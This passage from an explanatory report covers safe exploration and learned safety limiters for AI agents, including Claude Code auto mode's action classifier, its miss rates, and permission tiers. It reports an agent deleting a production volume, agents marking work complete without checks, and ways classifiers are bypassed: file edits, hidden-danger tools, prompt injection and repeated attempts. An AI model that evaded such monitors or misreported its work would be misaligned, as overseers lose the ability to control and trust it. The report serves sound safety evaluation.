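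| L (true value 1.73) | Radius of the known area | Share of the safe region found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 2 | 0.84% |
| 1.73 | 1 | 0.44% |

Overestimating L by 10% only lengthened exploration from eight rounds to ten, but overestimating L by 16% ended exploration almost immediately. The change is probably so sudden because positions and speeds in this task are whole numbers. If L is 2, the results of two neighbouring actions can be two units apart, which an L of 1.9 rules out.

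### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantees depend on a safe start, a correct L and a correct model of measurement error. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause call safe exploration hopeless for an agent that does not start somewhere safe.

Setting L too low is dangerous. Suppose the safety value near a crater falls by 4 per metre, but the rover's designers assumed 2. From a place with a value of 0.6, the rule allows the rover to go up to 0.3 metres away, where the true value could be −0.6. More data can make the error worse. If extra measurements raise the lower bound to 0.9, the rule allows the rover to go up to 0.45 metres away, where the true value could be −0.9.

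Setting L too high is safe but may leave the rover stuck. With L at 6 per metre, a lower bound of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.1 metres. If the map's cells are 0.25 metres apart, the rule does not admit even the nearest neighbouring cell.

Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until exploration makes progress, but never below the true value. This is hard to follow when nobody knows the true value. Statistical methods can estimate it from the steepest changes in earlier data. But if those data come from the safe set, they may contain no very steep changes, and the estimate will be too low for situations outside that set.

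Errors in the noise model are dangerous too. If a sensor always reads 0.3 too high, the rover will calculate a lower bound of 0.9 when it should be 0.6. More measurements will not correct this, because they all share the same error.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee allows a small probability of failure, which Murali and colleagues set at 5% for a whole run. They also used the same L for an artificial grid and for Mars, so the absence of violations there is encouraging but does not confirm that L was right for the Martian terrain.

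### Safe ground that the agent cannot reach

The rover may start on one plateau while a second lies beyond a strip of steep ground. The second plateau may be safe, but the rover can cross only places already admitted as safe, and the strip is too steep to be admitted. The rover is also blocked if the strip is safe but so close to the limit that measurement error always leaves some doubt. Better sensors would help only in this second case.

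Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same knowledge and measurement accuracy could certify anything beyond this point. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) accept a similar limit in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, which presents a method that lets simulated racing cars and drones learn without returning to a starting point between attempts. Their guarantee excludes any separate group of safe policies, because discovering one would require running policies that might be unsafe.

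People can get around the problem by supplying a second safe starting point. An operator who has checked the second plateau from above could carry the rover there and let it explore outwards. An engineer who knows that the ticket-fixing agent can safely edit a second service could give the agent access to that service directly.

Shinde and colleagues describe a riskier remedy, in which a stuck robot can reduce the safety margin in its estimates by 1% at a time, down to a fixed minimum. After 69 reductions, a margin of two standard deviations would shrink to one. For a place that only just passes the test, the estimated probability of being unsafe would then rise from about 2% to 16%. The robot can report the change first so that a person can decide whether reaching the goal is worth the extra risk.

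### Starting from a cautious policy

Mapping a safe set becomes impractical for robots with many moving parts, because there are too many situations to check. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026) starts from a cautious policy, which takes over when the agent might exceed the limit on unsafe behavior.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used 12. The model predicts that the agent will use another 8 if it takes its proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. It adds 6 for uncertainty, because the agent has little experience of this situation. The total is 26, so the cautious policy takes over at once. After more practice, the allowance for uncertainty falls to 2 and the total to 22, so the agent can take the same action. This loosens the limit without anyone having to list the safe situations.

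The agent practises in a simulation made up of several neural networks. It earns a bonus for visiting situations where the networks' predictions disagree, because it has the most to learn there. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the takeover only if it can do better itself.

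The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which adjusted its driving 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the trained car averaged about twice the cautious policy's reward, and its costs stayed within the budget throughout training.

The method assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every version of the car's behaviour that the designers consider possible, and the proof requires known limits on how fast costs and results can change. The budget limits only the average cost. The car also has to return to a starting position after each run, a requirement the researchers hope to remove in future work.

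### Shields that re-estimate risk

A hand-built shield needs the probability of every possible result. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) describes a shield that starts with only a list of possible results and learns their probabilities during training. The program counts how often each action leads to each result and calculates a range for each probability. By default, it rebuilds the shield from these ranges every 1,000 episodes.

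Suppose the risk of an action is somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. As data accumulate, the range narrows and the two shields tend to allow and block the same actions.

A pessimistic shield can block the data needed to loosen it, because it treats an untried action much like one that has repeatedly caused harm. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose a random action. When they made these random actions obey the shield too, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new, and in two of the five tasks it missed better routes. Letting the agent bypass the shield is unsuitable if a random action could do serious harm.

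In one task, the agent earned reward for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well but failed if it fell in. The table shows how the final policies performed.

| Shield during training | Reward | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Rebuilt every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
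| Rebuilt every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |

With the default setting, the learned shield was about as safe as one built from the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward. Rebuilding the shield more often made this agent safer but less useful. The pattern differed in other tasks, and no rebuilding interval was best for all of them.

Pessimism did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data about it. The shield then rated this route as safer than barely explored alternatives and kept the agent on it, though some of them may have been better.

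Safety also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let it take the dangerous road, and about 40% of episodes were unsafe. With shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

### Why software agents are harder

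The rule for admitting new situations works for a rover because places close together usually have similar slopes. Even for robots, designers have to choose the right way to measure distance. Shinde and colleagues' robot had to push unfamiliar containers around a table without tipping them over. The researchers recorded the robot's position relative to the container rather than the table, so earlier measurements still applied after the container moved.

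Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for most of the ticket-fixing agent's actions. Deleting a table called "orders_old" may be harmless, while deleting one called "orders" could stop the business, and the two commands differ by only a few characters. At PocketOS, the storage volume had the same name in staging and production. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause note that when the safety value jumps suddenly, no algorithm can keep every step safe without prior knowledge. With such jumps, no value of L is large enough. A language model could measure how similar two commands are in meaning, but that similarity would not limit how much their harm differs.

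Numerical settings are more promising. Suppose the agent can save money by giving a service less memory, but response times must not exceed 300 milliseconds. With 8 gigabytes, they are at most 200, which leaves 100 to spare. If the engineers are sure that each gigabyte removed adds at most 40 milliseconds, the agent can safely go down to 5.5 gigabytes, measure again and continue from there. But response times may jump when the service's data no longer fit in memory, so the engineers would have to set a memory minimum above that point.

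A shield that re-estimates risk needs no measure of distance, so it could suit a small part of the agent's work where engineers can list every possible outcome. For example, when the agent restarts a service, that service may recover, stay down or overload another, and the shield can count how often each happens. But it estimates the risk of each action in each situation separately, so restarts on the test systems would not improve its estimate for restarts during an outage.

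## Deciding when a learned limiter should replace built-in protections

The company's engineers cannot write a rule for every command that might do harm, and most of the ticket-fixing agent's work is too varied for a shield that needs a list of every possible outcome. So far they have made up for this by approving actions by hand. A learned limiter could take over some of these approvals, because it can judge actions that nobody anticipated. It can also make unexpected mistakes, so the company needs evidence that it would protect the systems better than whatever it replaces.

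### Training a safety critic

For robots, a learned limiter usually contains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how much danger an action leads to. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained one for a simulated four-legged robot. They recorded the robot's runs, labelled each moment by whether the robot failed within the next H steps, and trained the network to predict those labels. If a scuffed foot leads to a fall within H steps, the label marks the scuff as dangerous even though the robot is still upright.

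Failures become rarer as the robot improves, so the recent data contain fewer of them and the critic can get worse at recognizing them. Ju and colleagues therefore keep the failures in a separate store and take a fixed share of every training batch from it. They also train several critics and give more weight to the pessimistic ones, since a single network can make confident predictions about situations missing from its training data. Predicting 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best on rougher ground with stronger pushes. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to intervene too much.

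A method from October 2026 does without a fixed horizon. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give every situation s a harm score h(s), which is positive if any part of the robot is inside a protected area, such as the space around a person. The critic estimates the worst harm score that will ever occur if the robot takes action a now and then acts as safely as it can:

Q(s, a) = max(h(s), the lowest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′)

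Here s′ is the situation that action a leads to. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the protected area, so h is −0.5. If it takes another fast step, it will end up 0.1 metres inside the area even if it then brakes as hard as it can, so Q is 0.1. If it slows down now, it will never come closer than 0.2 metres, so Q is −0.2. An action counts as safe if its Q is zero or less.

Another network, the filter, learns to correct the robot's proposed actions. Leaving out a small safety margin, its training minimises:

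(executed action − proposed action)² + λ × max(0, Q of the executed action)

With a large λ, the filter leaves safe actions almost unchanged and adjusts dangerous ones just enough to make them safe. If a hard push leaves the robot with no safe action, the same formula favours the action with the lowest expected harm. The robot's walking policy trains with the filter on and receives only the ordinary reward.

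### A learned filter compared with an analytical one

An analytical filter calculates its corrections from equations. Zhang and colleagues compared one with FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to walk at a given speed while keeping its whole body out of protected areas. In a harder version, each run began with a push to the robot. A setting in the analytical filter controls how quickly the robot may approach a protected area.

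| Filter | Safe walking runs | Reward for walking | Safe runs after a push | Reward after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Analytical, setting 0 (strictest) | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Analytical, setting 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Analytical, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Analytical, setting 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 |
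| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

A rate of 99.95% means two unsafe runs out of 4,096. At that level of safety, FAITH earned 8% more reward for walking than the best analytical setting. After a push, FAITH's lead in safety was small enough to be due to chance. It also earned about a third less reward, because the robot had learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not safely stay on its feet.

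The two filters need different information in advance. The analytical filter needs a formula for what is safe and equations for how the robot moves. Zhang and colleagues gave it simplified equations that assume the robot can change speed instantly. On a much simpler task, moving an object along a line, a filter with this assumption and a loose setting failed on every run. A filter with exact equations never failed and earned slightly more reward than FAITH.

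FAITH doesn't need equations, but it needs a harm score for every situation and a simulator where the robot can break the rules many times. FAITH also needs careful tuning. On the line task, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the trained filter, and they report no safety statistics for their demonstrations on a real robot.

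Part of FAITH's advantage may also come from training the walking policy and the filter together, since the analytical filter was added to a finished policy. On a simulated driving task, FAITH's reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when its policy trained without the filter. An engineer with exact equations would therefore have little reason to replace an analytical filter. If the equations are only rough, a learned filter is worth trying, provided that the robot's failures during training can happen in simulation.

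### How a classifier judges a software agent's actions

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a similar critic for language-model agents. They trained a small language model on the outcomes of simulated driving and shopping, so that it could detect a dangerous action and propose a safer one. In the driving task, it protected several agents better than a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate collision. That monitor often detected danger too late for any recovery. But the new limiter detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempts failed. The method also requires a simulator that reports reliable outcomes, and a company's test systems may not show which changes would upset customers a month later.

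Commercial coding agents instead use an action classifier, a language model that reads the user's request and the agent's proposed action and decides whether to allow the action. The classifier learns what is dangerous mostly from its general training, and the makers refine its decisions with written instructions that they test on labelled examples.

The best-documented classifier runs in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files or editing project files needs no review, but most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. Its instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletions, searches for access tokens and production deployments, along with exceptions for routine work.

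The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and it keeps out malicious instructions that the agent may have read in a file. But it also gives the classifier less context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for instance, the classifier may not have enough information to determine whether that job belongs to the user.

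Each review begins with a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If this check flags the action, the model evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The extra reasoning removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the miss rate. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because it wanted users to be able to leave the agent working.

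### How Claude Code replaced its approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran most commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove fatigue, but a user who has stopped reading will approve a dangerous command as readily as a safe one.

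Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option, starting with a research preview for customers on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). The evidence at launch included two sets of real actions. Auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and it missed nine of 52 dangerous actions (17%). With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

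In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by improving the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

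In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. It also described a study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

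Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans that month. Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data.

This replaced the routine approval prompt, but several built-in protections remained:

- Users and administrators can still ban particular commands or require approval for them. These rules apply before the classifier sees the action.
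- Narrow allowlist entries still let routine commands through. Auto mode ignores broad entries that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
- If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.
- After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier also has "hard denials" that a user's request cannot override, such as the rule against sending secrets outside the organisation. These still depend on the classifier recognising the action, so Anthropic advises administrators to use an ordinary ban for anything that must never happen.

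The return to manual approval limits repeated attempts. Suppose the agent tries three versions of a dangerous action and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. With 20 attempts, it would be 98%. These figures are pessimistic because the classifier will often judge similar attempts the same way, but a limiter still should not give an agent unlimited tries.

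Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with the August result, because the testers were clicking through routine prompts. When it launched auto mode, Anthropic said moving to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### What the August study can and cannot show

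The study's main strength is that the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured, so they had no special reason to watch for danger. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance.

The results for individual commands also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, rather than six.

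But the testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer protecting her own company's database might read more carefully. The dangerous commands were also obvious and unrelated to the task. In real incidents, a dangerous action often looks like a sensible next step, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a volume to fix a credential problem. The classifier's 83% catch rate, though based on only 52 real cases, is therefore a better guide to such incidents than the 89% figure.

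The number of trials may also make the 89% look more precise than it is. If the testers saw only 50 different commands and the classifier treated each one consistently, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%. The study also did not measure false blocks, since it compared the two only on dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the study's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

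### Tests by other researchers

The miss rate depends heavily on the cases. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a request to cancel old jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Some of these were file edits, which the classifier never reviews. For example, when an agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the file that listed the stored files. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

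These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues designed their cases to be close to the limit of what the user had authorised, and such cases are probably a small part of ordinary work. However, these ambiguous cases may be more relevant to a company whose tickets are often vague.

A classifier cannot determine what a command will do from its text alone. For example, "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore built Caper (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026), which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then reads a summary of the effects and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

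An October 2026 comparison of several limiters included a set of 682 tasks covering many kinds of harm. Another set had 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, each with a matching task in which the tool really was harmless.

| Limiter | Varied tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-danger tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
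| CARE (fixed rules, with a language model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On the varied tasks, auto mode did no better than the mostly rule-based checker, with 101 harmful outcomes against 102. Differences in setup weaken this comparison, because auto mode ran on a different agent framework from CARE and used an OpenAI model as its classifier. The comparison between the two limiters inside Claude Code is better controlled, since only the approval method changed.

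Being stricter could not make up for the missing information. When Caper's model had to decide without seeing the effects, it blocked 62% of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm but left this rate unchanged. But Caper cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as an email already sent, and a malicious tool could behave well during the trial run and do its damage later.

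A limiter can also allow dangerous actions that no attack happened to use, even when few attacks succeed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by offering five limiters actions that a task did not need. In one task, an agent had to update a rent payment, and the test checked whether the limiter would also let it redirect another payment to a stranger. One limiter, auto mode, allowed 30% of the unnecessary actions, weighted by severity, compared with 8% to 13% for the other four. A simple list of the tools needed for each task allowed 36%.

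Auto mode was also the least obstructive, refusing between four and eight of 316 legitimate actions, while the others refused between 17 and 127. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers could score auto mode only on actions that its agent agreed to attempt, but it suggests that Anthropic's classifier is more convenient partly because it permits more actions.

### Cursor's automatic review

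Cursor has made a similar replacement, described in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Its classifier reviews actions that the company's allowlists and sandbox do not already cover. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can open files in the workspace, so it can check what a script contains before allowing the agent to run it. This should catch some dangers that a command's text does not reveal, but the classifier may also read files written by an attacker.

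Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' work, together with invented cases of rare dangers such as an agent reading secrets or changing production data. Cursor also ran the classifier several times on the same case. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the developers usually took this as a sign that the instructions were unclear.

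The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Previously, about 40% of actions were blocked for some of Cursor's business customers. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so these figures show that the classifier is convenient but not that it is safe. The 4% also includes dangerous actions that the classifier was right to block, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%.

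### The sum for 10,000 actions

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose the ticket-fixing agent takes 10,000 actions over two weeks, 25 per ticket, and ten of those actions are dangerous.

| Who decides | Dangerous actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People like the August testers | 8.6 | Unknown |
| Classifier, at its August miss rate | 1.1 | Unknown |
| Classifier, at its March miss rate | 1.7 | 40 |
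| Classifier, at the pessimistic end of the March interval | 3.0 | 40 |
| Classifier's quick check alone, in March | 0.7 | 850 |

At its March miss rate, the classifier lets through about seven fewer dangerous actions than people who click through prompts, but it blocks about 40 harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the agent can usually find another way to do the work. Using the quick check alone would stop one more dangerous action but add 810 false blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm that one action would do.

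The comparison also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier still blocks 40 harmless actions but prevents less than one dangerous action on average. If ten are dangerous, only about eight of its 48 blocks are correct. If engineers had to review every block, five out of six would be false alarms, and they might start approving those actions without checking them as well.

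### The case for keeping simple rules

In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison objects to relying on classifiers, arguing that AI-based protection is inherently unpredictable. He would rather run agents in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access. His argument is strong, because a classifier that blocks a command today may allow it tomorrow in a slightly different conversation. Updates can also undo earlier gains. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier after tests by Apollo Research, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

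After the August study, Willison agreed that approval fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asked for more independent evidence on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. His example was a project whose instructions tell the agent to download a malicious package before running the tests. The command itself looks harmless, so the results on hidden dangers support his concern.

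Anthropic's prompt injection results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the classifier. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If all ten attempts at an attack tend to have the same result, the zero-failure rule supports only the conclusion that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 4% of the time. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

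The reply to Willison is that a rule protects little if people click through it or switch it off. By June 2026, 43% of active Claude Code command-line users had allowed it to run programming languages such as Python without approval, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A sandbox avoids this problem only if it gets in the way rarely enough that people leave it on.

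Fixed rules also cannot express much of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code. An automated count matched only 16.6% of them to a built-in control, and a manual check suggested that about two-thirds of those matches were wrong. For example, a rule based on command patterns cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because it does not inspect file contents. Even a simple rule that requires approval for commands starting with "git push" misses the same command when an option comes between "git" and "push".

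Most of this disagreement disappears once the company separates the approval prompt from other built-in protections. The prompt's protection depends on a person's attention, which is no more predictable than a classifier, even though the prompt looks like a fixed rule. A database account without the right to delete prevents deletions whether or not anyone is paying attention. The evidence supports replacing prompts that people no longer read, but not giving the agent a more powerful account.

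### A rule for deciding

The company can replace a built-in protection with a learned limiter if it follows five steps:

1. Compare both on the same cases, including harmless ones.
2. Use the pessimistic end of the learned limiter's interval.
3. Weight every miss by the harm it would do.
4. Run both side by side before removing either.
5. Keep the built-in protection wherever a single miss would be serious harm.

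The same classifier can pass this test in one place and fail it in another. On the shared test systems, engineers approve hundreds of small commands a week. If they catch only 14% of the dangerous ones, as the August testers did, the classifier is clearly better even if it misses 30%. In production, engineers review about 20 changes a day and catch 80% of the harmful ones. The classifier looks slightly better than the engineers if it misses 17%, but it is worse if it misses 30%, so the company should keep the engineers' review. Both miss rates come from Anthropic's cases, so the company needs to repeat the comparison on its own cases.

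Counting misses can also give the wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues give an unnecessary action a weight of 1 if it is reversible and affects only the user, 3 if it is reversible but affects others, 9 if it is irreversible but affects only the user, and 27 if it is irreversible and affects others or involves money. Suppose the engineers miss six wrong settings on the test systems, with a total weight of 18. The classifier makes four fewer mistakes but does more harm, with a total weight of 30, because it misses one of these settings (3) and also lets the agent email a customer's data to the wrong person (27).

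These weights are only a convenient scale, and the company should use its own estimates instead where it has them. It has estimated the loss of its customer records at 10,000 hours of work and a wrong setting at three, a ratio far greater than the weights' 27 to 1.

The side-by-side trial is shadow running for the classifier. The engineers still decide, and then examine the cases where the classifier would have decided differently. This does not reveal dangerous actions that both the engineers and the classifier allow. In the August study there were 110 of these, and Anthropic knew about them only because it had planted the commands. The company should plant dangerous commands for the classifier too, as it can for its reviewers. By the zero-failure rule, about 60 different commands without a miss would support a miss rate below 5%, and 300 would support one below 1%. The test should include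 ambiguous requests and commands that hide the danger inside a script, since the classifier did worst on these. The company should repeat the test whenever the classifier's model or instructions change.

The ban on deleting data without a backup should stay whatever the trial shows. If the agent tried such a deletion five times a year and the classifier missed 17% of them, the company would lose a table about every 14 months.

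## Granting and withdrawing permissions for agents in use

The ban on deleting data without a backup never changes, but the company may loosen and tighten the ticket-fixing agent's other limits many times while the agent is in use. The company needs to settle beforehand who decides each change, what evidence they need, and what happens when the agent gets worse.

### One permission for each skill

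A single level of trust doesn't suit an agent whose reliability varies by task. After a year, an agent may restart stuck services reliably but still write poor database changes. A level high enough to let it restart services without approval would also let its database changes go unchecked, while a level low enough to have those changes reviewed would also require engineers to approve every restart.

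Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, therefore give the agent a separate permission for each skill. Their framework has four tiers.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watch people work | Guides what the agent infers |
| Sandbox | Write drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Propose work that is meant for use | Approves each item before it takes effect |
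| Autonomous | Do the work under continuous monitoring | Steps in only when something unusual happens |

The agent can never promote itself. To leave the first tier, it needs only a person's authorisation after a period of watching. Each later promotion has to meet this rule:

promote if ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), and ρ(now) ≤ τ, and S ≥ p, and H = 1

- ρ is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The windows do not overlap.
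- τ is the highest correction rate the company will accept.
- S is the share of outputs that an automatic scorer rates as good enough, and p is the lowest acceptable share. This condition applies only if the company has a scorer it has checked.
- H is 1 if a person has recorded a decision to promote, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a window is 100 production changes, or one week's work, and the threshold τ is 2%. Over four weeks, engineers correct 6, 4, 3 and 2 of the agent's changes. The latest correction rate, 2%, is below the 6% of three windows earlier and no higher than τ, so an engineer may now promote the agent.

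An agent that needed no corrections in either window fails the first condition, because zero is not less than zero. An agent with a steady correction rate of 2% passes it about 40% of the time by luck. A better test would require the rate to be no higher than it was three windows ago. The second condition is weak with windows this short, since an agent whose true rate is 5% has a 12% chance of needing two corrections or fewer in 100 changes. Weber and Taneja leave the window size and thresholds open, so the company would have to work them out from the harm it can accept, as it did for its gate of 3,000 changes. Engineers also correct some changes only for style, so not every correction indicates a failure.

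A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped reading, so Weber and Taneja, too, recommend testing them with planted faults. The person who signs the promotion can also become careless. It helps to record who signed, the evidence, the agent's version and the permission's expiry date.

Demotion, unlike promotion, doesn't require anyone's signature. The agent drops a tier in a skill as soon as its correction rate rises above a set limit, or when its current work looks too different from its past work. This difference makes sense because an unnecessary demotion takes up some of the engineers' time, while a late one can harm users.

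The limit for demotion should be well above the limit for promotion. If both were 2%, a steady agent with a true rate of 2% would lose its permission in about one window in three. If demotion starts above 5%, the same agent loses it in about one window in 65, or every 15 months. An agent whose rate has jumped to 10% would still have a 94% chance of demotion after one window.

Narrowly defined skills give cleaner evidence but less of it. If the company treats restarting each service as a separate skill, most skills will never have enough trials to pass a gate. Granting permissions one skill at a time can also allow dangerous combinations, such as reading private data and contacting outside websites.

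### What researchers have tested

Correction rates depend on people noticing what is wrong. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, look instead for independent evidence that the agent's work is finished. In 45 sessions between one developer and a coding agent, they estimate that 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them without a check in between. A check could be as simple as running the edited script or opening the page in a browser. The prototype recorded only that a check ran, so it also counted checks that failed.

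One proposal has five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. At the third, the agent would hand back work without step-by-step approval, and a person would review only the items that lack proof or have conflicting evidence. At the fourth, agents would build on each other's work, and at least 95% of the items they call complete would need proof, compared with 42% in the 45 sessions. An agent would lose its level automatically if the evidence got worse, for example after a model upgrade.

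One requirement is that no passwords or tokens leak into the records. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in the logs of 16 of the 45 sessions, partly because the agent repeated them in its own messages and commands. Like the forgotten file at PocketOS, such logs could give an agent more access than its level allows.

For Shajari, an agent's permission can change even when the agent does not. A person sets a ceiling, and the agent's permission rises and falls beneath it as evidence and conditions change. For example, a trading agent may have shown that it works well in calm markets. If the market is suddenly disrupted, that evidence no longer applies, so the agent has to trade smaller amounts, ask for approval or only make recommendations. Similarly, the ticket-fixing agent should need approval for production changes whenever the automatic rollback isn't working.

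The design also guards against out-of-date approvals. Each approval carries the version number of the permissions in force when it was granted. If an order enters a queue under version 41 and version 42 narrows the permissions before the order reaches the market, the gateway rejects the order. Without this check, a production change that an engineer approved on Friday afternoon could still go live at midnight, even if the company had withdrawn the permission at eight.

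| Proposal | What promotion needs | What causes demotion | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate, and a recorded human decision | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar work | Scoring of answers, and recovery after a change of topic |
| Khan and Kumar | Enough proof of finished work for that level and kind of task | A measurement that crosses its limit | The measurements, on one developer's sessions |
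| Shajari | Valid evidence that applies now, within a ceiling set by a person | Loss of that evidence, or a change in conditions | Shrinking, recovery and rejection of old approvals, in simulated trading |

The promotion rules in the first two rows are only proposals. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each part, in which the average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topic changed and recovered when the system switched technique. Another language model gave the scores, and they did not affect any agent's permissions. Shajari's tests go furthest because they include withdrawing permissions, but they show only that the software follows its own rules in one setting. None of the three compares how much harm agents do under such a system with how much they do under fixed limits.

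### How users loosen limits in practice

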